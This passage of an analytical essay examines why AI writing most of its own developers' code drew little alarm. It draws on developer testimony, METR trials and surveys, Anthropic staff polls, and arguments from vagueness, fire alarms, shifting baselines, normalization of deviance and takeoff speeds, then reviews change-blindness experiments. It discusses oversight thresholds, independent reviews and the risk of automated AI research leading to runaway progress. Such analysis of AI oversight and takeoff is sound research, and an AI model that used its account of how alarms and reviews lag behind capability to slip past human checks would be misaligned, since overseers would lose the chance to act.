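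A policy could combine more than one of these measures. It could require a company to admit independent reviewers once an outside measure that moves early, such as the time horizon, reached a set level, and the reviewers would then look directly for faster progress. If Anthropic had committed to this at a time horizon of eight hours, a review as long as METR's could have started in late February and finished in May, two months before METR thinks the company may have crossed its threshold. The reviewers would have had only about seven months of faster progress to study, and in April outsiders couldn't tell the acceleration from noise, so the reviewers might well have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold. A rule requiring a new review every three months would have brought them back in August, when Anthropic was publishing its estimate of less than a factor of 2.

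## What developers, researchers and the public reported noticing

METR and Anthropic could not measure the faster pace until about a year after it began. By January 2026, some programmers had reported a change they could see in their own work, but they disagreed about when it happened, and timed trials show that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### Testimony that there was a moment

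On 4 January 2026, Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 "in November represent an inflection point", and Martin Fowler's website quoted the passage that May in *November Inflection*. Later in May, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) wrote that coding agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work", so a programmer could use one every day without spending most of the time fixing its mistakes. He traced this to training that OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing for most of 2025. Small gains in reliability add up over a long task, so gradual training could still produce a sudden change in usefulness.

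The "November" inflection is less exactly dated than its name suggests, and people seem to have recognized it over several weeks. Willison said the improvement took "a little while" to become clear. GPT-5.2 came out in December, though Fowler's entry still places it in November. Willison now names GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2 on the page where he collects his posts about the inflection.

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, is a stronger witness because his earlier opinion is on record. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "they just don't work". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left 20% to agents, then reversed those shares in December. He called this the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy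 says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that in early 2026 an agent built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, which he said would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

Karpathy changed his habits abruptly, but his percentages measure how much work he handed to agents. A modest improvement can change that share a lot once an agent is good enough to trust.

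Other programmers chose an earlier date or couldn't choose one. Ronacher (2025) quotes himself writing that June that he was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off", which he would not have believed six months earlier. Lawson (2026), in *AI tribalism*, says that "some threshold was reached" in 2025, but he doesn't know whether to credit Opus 4.5, a training method or the design of Claude Code. He noticed "more and more" that typing code by hand made no sense. Adam Tornhill realised only afterwards that he had written his last code by hand. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that code became disposable "practically overnight", but she dates the change only to 2025.

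Daniel O'Connell saw "no single point" but also dated a change to November 2025. He may have been talking about two different things. He went on to tell Cybernews of "more and more places where the computers generate all code", which describes workplaces adopting the tools, while his November date refers to how good Claude Code had become.

The proposed dates for a jump, including those in earlier sections, run from March 2025 to February 2026, with a cluster in November and December. The cluster would be good evidence of a jump if people had chosen their dates independently. Karpathy was describing his own habits, so he didn't need to rely on anyone else's date. People who spoke later, including Fowler and O'Connell, may have adopted the month from others along with the name.

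Willison has since found more turning points. *LLM April Inflection Point*, by Fonseca, quotes him on a second one in April 2026, when the revenue from coding agents began to show. On 24 November 2026 Willison published a post titled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months". The April point was about revenue rather than what models could do, but each additional point makes the year look more like a steady climb with some larger steps.

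### What they made of it

The programmers who noticed a jump in what the tools could do mostly drew conclusions about programming. Karpathy warned of a flood of almost-right code and said he was getting worse at writing code by hand. Willison recalls that "a whole lot of us" tried the new agents over the Christmas break, and that some got over-excited. He started several wildly ambitious projects and has since quietly dropped many of them. One was a slow, buggy version of JavaScript, which he admits nobody needed.

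According to Willison, programmers who encountered the new agents suddenly were excited, not alarmed. This is only one person's recollection, but it is some evidence against the idea that people kept quiet because the change was gradual.

Lawson, by contrast, describes colleagues who know AI well and are barely impressed when an agent builds a C compiler that can compile the Linux kernel, because they expect something more amazing soon. He writes that such feats have become so common that "we hardly notice them anymore". This is the reaction we would expect from people who see every step if gradual progress makes advances harder to notice.

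### What happened when METR timed developers

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

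The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it says little about current ones. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

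METR considers the later data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many of the developers who expected most from AI wouldn't take part, because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks on which METR had ruled out using AI. Others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken.

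The speedup measured for the ten returning developers in the later study is close to the one the original group wrongly believed they had in the earlier study. If the returning developers had said "20% faster" both times, a survey would have shown no change, even as AI went from slowing them down to speeding them up. The intervals are too wide to be sure that this shift happened, but the example shows how relying on self-reports could lead researchers to miss a real change or date it too early.

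Developers' refusals to work without AI may be better evidence that they noticed a change than anything they said, because refusing cost them money. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which would have put off some people whatever they thought of AI. METR links the refusals mainly to rising expectations as agents spread through 2025, and doesn't tie them to a particular month.

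Developers had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up, although the first trial shows that they could badly misjudge the size of the effect. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI.

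### Surveys of developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. In its 2025 survey, 47% of respondents said they used AI tools daily. Yet favourable views of the tools had dropped from 70% to 60%, according to Dubach, and 46% of developers did not trust what the tools produced. The most common frustration, which 66% named, was code that was almost right. Anyone looking for a sign that AI had reached a threshold would have found developers growing more critical of it. An annual survey also can't show whether a rise happened in one month or steadily over twelve.

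METR asked more directly about change over time. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, among them software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR (2026) reports the median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work:

- **March 2025, from memory:** 1.3 times
- **March 2026:** 2 times
- **March 2027, as a forecast:** 2.5 times

The estimates rise each time, but three estimates a year apart can't show whether the increase was smooth. The first was also recalled from memory, and it refers to a time when METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The trial involved different people and a different question, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but it is a reason to doubt the recalled estimate.

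Respondents had been using coding agents for seven months on average, so the average start was around August 2025, before the November models. They also expected a smaller gain over the next year (25%) than over the last one (more than 50%). According to Anthropic, the length of task that models could complete was then doubling roughly every four months, which is about eightfold a year.

METR asked about value because people tend to give higher estimates when they think about speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, saving a lot of time but adding little value to the project. The median answer to METR's speed question was 3x, compared with 1.4x to 2x for the three versions of its value question.

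Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample could easily lean towards those with strong feelings about AI.

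### What Anthropic's staff reported

Staff at Anthropic have reported much larger gains than METR's respondents did. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, in informal Slack polls, staff put the gain from the company's best internal model at around 12 times. The Indian Express gives 12 as the average and says it was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, while Infobae reports it as the upper end.

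METR gave these polls very little weight. Infobae reports that this was because staff had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not an acceleration of the whole company. Given that distinction, the polls could be right and still be consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

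METR had already raised similar objections in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It wrote that the report's survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain without relying on self-reported productivity. He applied several standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day. All the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that each new line is as good and as concise as a line written before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If Kwa is right, Anthropic's staff were correct that the gain was large,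 though his lower limit is still well below their estimate of 4 times.

Even people with better access seem unsure how much AI speeds up their work. Responding to METR's November report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat.

### What specialists feared and forecast

Specialists had identified the danger of automating AI research before anyone could measure it. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on a 2025 study that asked 25 AI experts about such automation. All but two said it could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress as machines design better machines. Twenty rated it a "severe and urgent" risk. The group is too small to represent the field, and its members were judging a possibility, not reporting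 that it had begun. But a lack of concern among experts like these can't explain why there was so little alarm. Semafor reported their concern in the last sentence of a short newsletter item in May 2026.

Some people who feared automated research in principle still didn't expect it to speed things up in 2026. Greenblatt's forecast for the year turned out far too low, and Zvi says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Zvi was not surprised, however. He points out that people with inside information had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that the situation was grim, and he wonders why others hadn't believed them.

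Forecasters outside Anthropic had guessed low, while its staff gave a number six times METR's. Both groups were looking at the same acceleration, but staff felt it in their own tasks, where it was largest, and forecasters were trying to predict the pace of a whole company. A government could not have learned from either kind of report how much faster AI was improving.

### What the public could see

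When Karpathy described his change of habits in early 2026, he guessed that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through something similar, while public awareness was in the low single digits. This was his impression, not a poll result, and it concerned the change in programming generally rather than the more specific fact that AI writes most of the code at particular AI companies. Anthropic did not publish its own figure, over 80%, until June.

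Shakeel Hashim's *The unseen acceleration*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer on 19 December 2025, had drawn attention to the same gap. Hashim argues that most of that year's visible progress was in coding agents, which he calls "entirely inaccessible to most people (including journalists and policymakers)". He cites a report in The Information that improvements to OpenAI's models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, since the existing models already handled ordinary questions well. He also says the advances were more incremental, and worries that people who can't take in the pace of AI development can't prepare for it.

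Hashim's two reasons may apply to different groups. Small steps could have hidden the change from people who used coding agents every day. Most of the public may have missed it more because they had never used an agent than because it was gradual. Someone who asked ChatGPT about recipes would have missed a sudden leap in coding too.

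## Arguments for and against gradualness as the cause of silence

Gradualness can only explain the silence of people who were watching, mainly developers, AI researchers, and the journalists and officials who followed the companies' announcements. There are several reasons to think small steps would have kept them quiet, but a well-known argument in AI safety is that small steps should have made it easier to raise the alarm.

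### No line to cross

"AI writes its own code" is vague in the way that "heap" is vague. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn something into a heap, yet enough grains make one. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for heap. Applied to the share of a company's code that AI writes, it runs:

1. A share of 3% is no cause for alarm.
2. If a given share is no cause for alarm, then a share one percentage point higher is no cause for alarm either.
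3. Therefore a share of 80% is no cause for alarm.

A rise from 3% to 80% consists of 77 one-point steps, and each looks safe because nobody could defend a rule that 41% is fine and 42% is an emergency. But by the same reasoning, someone who starts out alarmed at 80% and subtracts one point at a time will conclude that 3% was alarming too. Since this argument supports calm and panic equally well, it can't justify either.

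One solution treats truth as a matter of degree. Suppose "this is no cause for alarm" is completely true at 3% and becomes steadily less true until it is completely false at 80%. Each additional point then lowers its truth by 1/77, or about 1.3%. The claim that one more point makes no difference is 98.7% true at every step, which makes it hard to reject, but over 77 steps the small errors add up to a completely false conclusion.

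Vagueness could keep people quiet even if none of them accepted the conclusion. Suppose someone asks an engineer every month whether it is time to worry. The engineer can say "not yet" without justifying the timing, but to say yes has to explain why this month and not last month, when AI's share was only a few points lower. The pace matters in this argument because an overnight jump from 3% to 80% would have passed every plausible cut-off at once, and the engineer wouldn't have had to defend a particular one.

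Gradualness explains the silence less well for people who rarely saw the figures. Google's last two published increases were 20 and 25 points, and few people would think it obvious that steps that large make no difference.

A cut-off agreed in advance, say 50%, solves the engineer's problem. Asked "Why now?", the engineer can answer that everyone settled on this number before they knew when AI would reach it. Legislatures likewise set a fixed voting age, even though people mature gradually. Grace recommends that people choose a personal trigger ahead of time, so that they notice "if your standards are slipping". She also points out that a cautious rule written long before an emergency doesn't make its author look frightened.

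However, the number is still arbitrary, and anyone who wants to continue past it can truthfully say that it is. A cut-off also replaces some of the vagueness about what is "alarming" with vagueness about what counts as "written by AI". Google's code-completion tool supplied either under a third or over two-thirds of the same code, depending on how one counts pasted text, so a 50% cut-off would not have helped until someone decided how to count it. Setting a cut-off doesn't make anyone act, either. Officials enforce the voting age, whereas Anthropic wrote its own threshold, judged when it had met it, and could change it.

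### Smoke that people can argue about

Yudkowsky's argument in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* is about embarrassment:

1. People who suspect a danger hold back for fear of looking foolish.
2. They lose that fear only when a signal makes it common knowledge that reacting is acceptable, so that everyone knows that everyone else knows.
3. No development short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be such a signal.
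4. Therefore people will hold back until it is too late.

To support the first two premises, he points out that people obey a fire alarm but sit through smoke, even though smoke is stronger evidence of fire. So they stay because they lack permission to react. He suggests that readers test this on themselves by imagining that they believe AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that everyone else believes it too and agrees on what to do. If acting now feels much easier, then uncertainty about the date wasn't the real obstacle.

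For the third premise, he looks at the signs that leading researchers said would convince them. One was that their work would stop feeling difficult. But employers pay engineers on the most advanced projects to do whatever is still difficult, so that sign never appears. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code and engineers now struggle to review it fast enough.

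Smaller signs may be easier to explain away, but this argument doesn't depend on gradualness, since people can dispute a sudden announcement too.

In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace doubts that even fire alarms work the way the account claims, because people often ignore them. She cites a filmed experiment in which people stayed in a smoky room while an alarm rang. She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers there had wanted to finish their meals, though she isn't sure that this explains the deaths.

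When alarms do get people out, Grace thinks the reasons are more ordinary. The noise wakes people who are asleep, or is too unpleasant to sit through. In a school or dormitory, an authority has ordered everyone to leave. An alarm also gives nervous people something to cite other than their own fear. Evidence can do the same, to varying degrees, without any single event that convinces everyone. Her examples of such evidence already available from AI in 2021 include "AI can write code".

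She describes a conversation that escalates, rather than one decisive signal. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person sniffs, and a third gets up to look. Once one person leaves, the next feels less embarrassed to follow. She thinks something similar happened with the ozone layer, which a few people first worried about and then investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain chemicals were destroying the layer, and countries began to ban them.

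Gradual change suits this process because it keeps supplying new evidence to discuss. The 2026 statements about AI building AI, from BekahHW's complaint in March to Anthropic's report in June, look more like an escalating conversation than a constant silence.

But public debate can move more slowly than the danger grows. Grace wrote that she was more worried about AI than most people, and suspected that the moment when everyone agreed to act would come too late. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold during a two-year public debate. Gradualness would then have delayed the alarm without preventing it.

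### Standards that move with the tools

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how "shifting baseline syndrome" could lead scientists to overlook the long decline of the world's fish. Each generation treated the stocks at the start of its own careers as normal and measured losses from there. If a stock shrinks by 1% a year, a scientist with a 30-year career sees it fall by 26%. After four successive careers the stock has fallen by 70%, but no scientist has seen it fall by more than 26%.

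Applied to AI coding, the argument needs two premises: that people judge each new tool against the tools they have recently become used to, and that the new tool is never much better than those. If both are true, no release looks like a large change, however far the tools have come since 2021.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Pauly's scientists hadn't seen the earlier seas, but the whole history of AI coding tools spans only a few years of one career, so many programmers would have had to forget changes they had lived through. Their baseline would also have had to move quickly, because at the recent pace time horizons grow only 19% in a month but eightfold in a year, which is hard to overlook.

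People may misremember even a recent baseline. Technical workers in METR's survey reported a rise from 1.3 to 2, an improvement of 54%. If AI had at first slowed them down as much as it slowed the developers in METR's first trial, the starting figure would have been about 0.84 and the improvement about 138%. By remembering the old tools as better than they were, the workers would have missed more than half of the progress. The survey and the trial aren't directly comparable, so this only illustrates how the effect could work.

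A change of standards can also be reasonable. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* defends people who stop being impressed once a machine has done something, because the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky argues that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without techniques that were useful for much else. AlphaGo's later success at the board game Go taught them more about AI, because its methods were more general.

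So a programmer who isn't alarmed by AI-written code may have forgotten what the tools were like in 2021, or may have learned that programming is easier to automate than it seemed. Salvaggio's point that computers can check code automatically is a reason to think the second. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists other feats that people once expected to show that AGI was near, such as playing chess and Go, creating art and driving cars. People never widely agreed beforehand on what any of these would prove, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether someone has forgotten or learned. Written predictions would help. If someone wrote in 2021 that they would be alarmed when AI wrote most of a company's code, and they weren't alarmed in 2026, we could at least ask what they had learned since.

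Moving baselines also explain only why people failed to notice how much the tools had changed. The programmers who came back to coding agents at Christmas 2025 were comparing them with older versions and did notice, but Willison remembers them as excited.

### Whether anyone was breaking a rule

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of *normalization of deviance* by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Over several years, engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, NASA took this as support for its view that the erosion was acceptable. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's account to the companies building advanced AI.

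The argument is that an organisation departs from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and its members take the lack of disaster as evidence of safety. The departure becomes the new norm, and the next one starts from there. Nobody has to be reckless. Barkett and colleagues describe four conditions that drive the process:

- **Production pressure:** people who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger, when others should have to prove that there isn't.
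- **False assurance from past success:** every uneventful launch or release makes the next one easier to approve.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of labour keeps safety information from reaching the people who could act on it.
- **Weak independent oversight:** regulators come to rely on the companies they are supposed to check.

Another of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, more closely resembles the growth of coding agents. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, at first only in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed after faulty sensor data triggered the software. Coding agents also gained authority in small steps, each of which could seem reasonable to the person in charge.

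Deviance requires a norm, though, and no rule limited how much of a company's code AI could write, so Anthropic didn't break one when Claude's share passed 50%. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no mature safety standard, and write that practices which would count as deviant under one "simply become the standard". That description is fair, but it's closer to a moving baseline than to what happened at NASA, which had detailed procedures.

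Two norms did weaken. Programmers on many projects expect a person to read new code before merging it. Sumner merged the Bun port without reading all of it, and it worked. A success like that makes it easier to skip a full reading next time. Anthropic also removed its written pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, so training them without those safeguards would no longer break the company's own policy.

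Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing normalization from ordinary learning by looking at when companies revise their safety policies. If revisions follow new safety information, the companies are learning, but if they follow competitors' moves and loosen the rules, that points to normalization. Anthropic's record is mixed, and a handful of revisions by one company can't settle the question. Its current policy makes a pause depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors, which fits normalization. Yet in August 2026 it raised its risk rating for misaligned models even though it could probably have defended the old one.

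The three disasters don't show how often this process ends badly, either, because Barkett and colleagues chose them for how thoroughly investigators had documented them. The researchers write that the signs they see in AI companies are consistent with normalization but don't prove it.

Even if they are right, normalization predicts that people will raise warnings and organisations will overrule them, which is different from silence. In all three cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels. The night before the Challenger launch, for example, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in the cold and were overruled. Applied to AI, the theory suggests looking inside the companies for objections that never changed a decision, which outsiders would often mistake for silence.

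### Why small steps should help

The case for the opposite view starts from what people in AI safety call a slow takeoff. Paul Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, defines this as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. He expects weaker AI systems to have transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

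From a slow takeoff, a hopeful conclusion takes three premises:

1. Weaker versions of a dangerous technology arrive first, where people can see them.
2. People recognise them as early forms of the danger.
3. The gap before the dangerous version is long enough for a response.
4. Therefore gradual progress gives people a better chance to protect themselves than a sudden leap would.

AI coding fits the first premise well. Copilot came five years before agents ported Bun, and each stage gave people a chance to study the next problem while it was still small. Anthropic had time to write a threshold before meeting it. METR had time to develop a way to measure progress and then spend eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research while people still directed it. A leap from code completion to fully automated research would have allowed none of this, so in this respect gradualness made the November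 warning possible.

More steps also mean more chances for someone to raise the alarm. Suppose AI coding had arrived in nine steps, each with an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm. The chance of at least one alarm would be 61%. If each step had only a 2% chance, the total would be 17%. Gradualness therefore suppresses alarm only if the steps together are less likely to set one off than a single leap would be.

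The steps aren't really independent, and most of the disagreement is about how each one affects the next. With moving baselines or normalization, letting one step pass makes people more likely to let the next one pass. In an escalating conversation, anyone who speaks up makes it easier for the next person to do so.

Some people did see Copilot as an early sign of danger in 2021, but the danger they saw was often that programmers would lose their jobs. The idea that it was an early stage of AI building AI was less obvious, because a tool that finishes lines of code looks the same whether its user is building a shop's website or a language model.

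The premise about time is the weakest, because a takeoff can be gradual and still leave very little time. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

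Economic signs could also come late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI may have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms it. Suppose AI accounts for 0.5% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. In the third year the whole economy grows by less than 5%, although AI output has grown to eight times its original size. By the seventh year growth is about 24%. This is a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, because output doubles between the end of the fourth year and the end of the eighth and never doubles within a single year. But someone who watched only total growth would have had little warning for the first three years. Measures of AI itself, such as time horizons, would have shown AI's growth sooner.

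### The assumption that people won't react

Explanations based on gradualness tend to treat the public as passive. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that two recent scenarios of people gradually losing control to AI reduce them to "relatively static onlookers". One scenario uses the image of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Jedlička objects that both include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political organisation and open conflict.

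His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early versions of the same reaction in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike in which screenwriters demanded limits on AI. He also expects skilled professionals to organise better than earlier workers did. A movement can spread quickly even if the problem behind it grows slowly.

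This is a good reason not to assume that gradual change leaves people passive. It is weaker evidence about the silence over AI building AI, because the Luddites and the screenwriters were defending their own work. When Claude writes training code at Anthropic, nobody outside the company loses anything they can point to that day. Jedlička also concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and uses the historical cases to suggest possibilities, not as proof. If he is right, people were more likely to react to AI coding once they lost something because of it, whether or not it had crossed a threshold.

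### What each argument predicts

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | The same total change causes less alarm in many small steps, and an agreed cut-off restores the alarm | People ignore large steps as well, or ignore the agreed cut-off |
| Common knowledge | People worry more in private than in public, after sudden changes as well as gradual ones | People who are quiet in public are also calm in private |
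| Escalating conversation | Concern spreads in stages, and each person who speaks makes others more likely to | Concern stays flat despite mounting evidence and public warnings |
| Moving baselines | People remember old tools as better than they were, and a reminder makes them more concerned | People remember the old tools accurately and are still unconcerned |
| Normalization of deviance | Companies loosen safety rules after uneventful releases and overrule the people who object | Companies loosen rules only when new safety evidence supports it |
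| Early warning from weaker versions | Precautions grow along with capability | Precautions fall further behind with each release |
| Resistance | People organise against AI where it costs them something, even if it arrives slowly | Many people suffer large losses and few organise |

Vagueness and moving baselines are easy to confuse because both imply that small steps dampen the reaction, but they have different remedies. An agreed cut-off should help someone who remembers the 2021 tools perfectly but can't say when to start worrying. Someone who has forgotten how limited those tools were should benefit from a demonstration of them, even without an agreed cut-off. If embarrassment is the obstacle, neither remedy will do much in private, and people will speak up only once they learn that others are worried too.

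## Experiments on whether people notice and act on gradual change

Psychologists have compared how people react to slow and sudden changes, using photographs, jars of pennies and coloured dots. Other experiments kept the pace the same and varied something else, such as who was in the room, so they can show whether people stay quiet for reasons unrelated to pace.

People may not notice a change, may notice it but judge it unimportant, or may judge it important and still not act. These failures need different remedies. A clearer chart might help someone who hasn't noticed the change, but it wouldn't help someone who has read the chart and is waiting for others to act first.

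Healthy frogs don't sit in slowly heated water until it boils, though the story that they do is the usual illustration of failing to notice gradual change. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed in slowly heated water if he had removed their brains, while intact frogs tried to get out at about 25°C. Another experimenter soon reported that intact frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough. But the zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians tolerate heat, said that a frog becomes more active as the water warms and leaves if it can.

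### Slow changes in a photograph

People miss slow changes in front of their eyes. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. In one, the chimney of a house faded away. The viewers knew something was changing and tried to find it, and at the end they clicked where they thought it had happened. A second group saw the original photograph, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. A third group, of nine people, saw the two versions swapped instantly with no blank screen.

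| How the change happened | Object appeared or disappeared | Object changed colour |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly | 97% found it | 92% found it |
| Slowly, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| During a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| No change shown; people guessed what might change | 16% | 20% |

The other groups were also small, with 11 to 13 people each, but everyone looked at about 60 photographs. The gap between 64% and 57% could easily be chance, and the gap between 31% and 41% is only just statistically significant.

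The figures for slow changes are too high because some people clicked on the right place by luck. If people who saw nothing guessed as well as the guessing group, viewers actually saw only about 14% of the slow colour changes. Bigger changes weren't reliably easier to find. A slow change was visible to anyone who happened to be looking at the right spot, but it didn't attract attention to that spot.

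Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a slow change expect to notice it, so they don't memorise the starting picture. People who expect a blank screen know they will need to remember it. One participant in a pilot study worked this out and studied each picture at the start, closed her eyes until the change was over, and then compared the two pictures.

The programmers who came back to coding agents at Christmas 2025 made a similar comparison by accident. A daily user could have done the same by keeping a list of failed tasks and retrying them every few months. The photographs are a poor model in one respect, because the viewers had 12 seconds and no second chance, while a programmer who misses an improvement in March can still discover it in April.

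### The same warming as a line and as a lake

Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether the way a slow change is shown affects how serious people think it is. They told 799 people in the United States about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The rest saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers paired the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

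People who saw the lake graph rated the town as more affected by climate change, averaging 7.5 out of 10 against 6.6 for the other group. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers* (2025) gives the effect as 0.40 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the lake graph would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time.

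The team got the same result with 440 new people, and again with 301 people when it drew a trend line through the temperatures. The result also held for 247 people who saw records from real lakes, with ratings of 7.8 and 6.7. The same team ran all three replications.

One reason for the difference is that the lake graph seemed to show a sudden shift, although the researchers had generated the data for both graphs with a constant rate of change. In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought there was a point at which the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the change. People who perceived a shift rated the impact higher, whichever graph they had seen.

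A statistical model that looked for the most likely turning point made the same mistake. A small rise in a temperature graph can pass for ordinary year-to-year variation, but if a lake used to freeze most winters and now usually doesn't, its record looks more like two climates with a break between them.

A coding agent usually either finishes a long job or fails, so its results resemble the lake more than the temperature line. Suppose its success rate climbs steadily from 20% to 80% over a year. Someone who gives it one long job a week will see mostly failures and then mostly successes, and may remember a turning point that never happened. Willison's description of agents going from "often-work to mostly-work" could fit either a real jump or a steady climb. This makes the accounts of Willison and others who felt a jump in late 2025 weaker evidence that capability itself jumped.

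But this kind of illusion can't fully explain why so many programmers chose November and December. Liu and colleagues showed many people the same few graphs, so it isn't surprising that they tended to pick the same years. The programmers were giving agents different jobs, so their illusions should have been spread more widely over the year.

The experiment is also weak support for the idea that gradual change leaves people indifferent. The people who saw the temperature line still rated the impact at 6.6 out of 10. They saw 80 years of data in about two minutes, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is unlike living through the change. Their ratings of how much the climate had affected a town also don't show whether they would act on the change.

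### The penny jars

The experiment closest to the claim about AI coding, in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), compared how people responded to the same wrongdoing when it grew slowly and when it began abruptly. Seventy-six people, most of them students, looked at pictures of jars holding about $10 in pennies and decided whether to approve someone else's estimate of the amount. Approving an estimate meant signing a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10%.

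Approvers earned 4% of any estimate they approved. There was a 10% chance of a check, and approvers lost $5 if caught approving an estimate that was off by more than 10%. Approving a false estimate of $14 therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents on average in penalties, a gain of about 6 cents.

For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round, from $10 to $14. For the others, they stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds, and participants approved 52% of them after the slow rise and 24% after the jump. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43% and 12%. Participants then made their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 after the slow rise and $10.23 after the jump.

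Bazerman no longer stands by these results. In the Many Co-Authors project, Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on the project's page *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, which didn't confirm the original result. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper and that he had never had the raw data.

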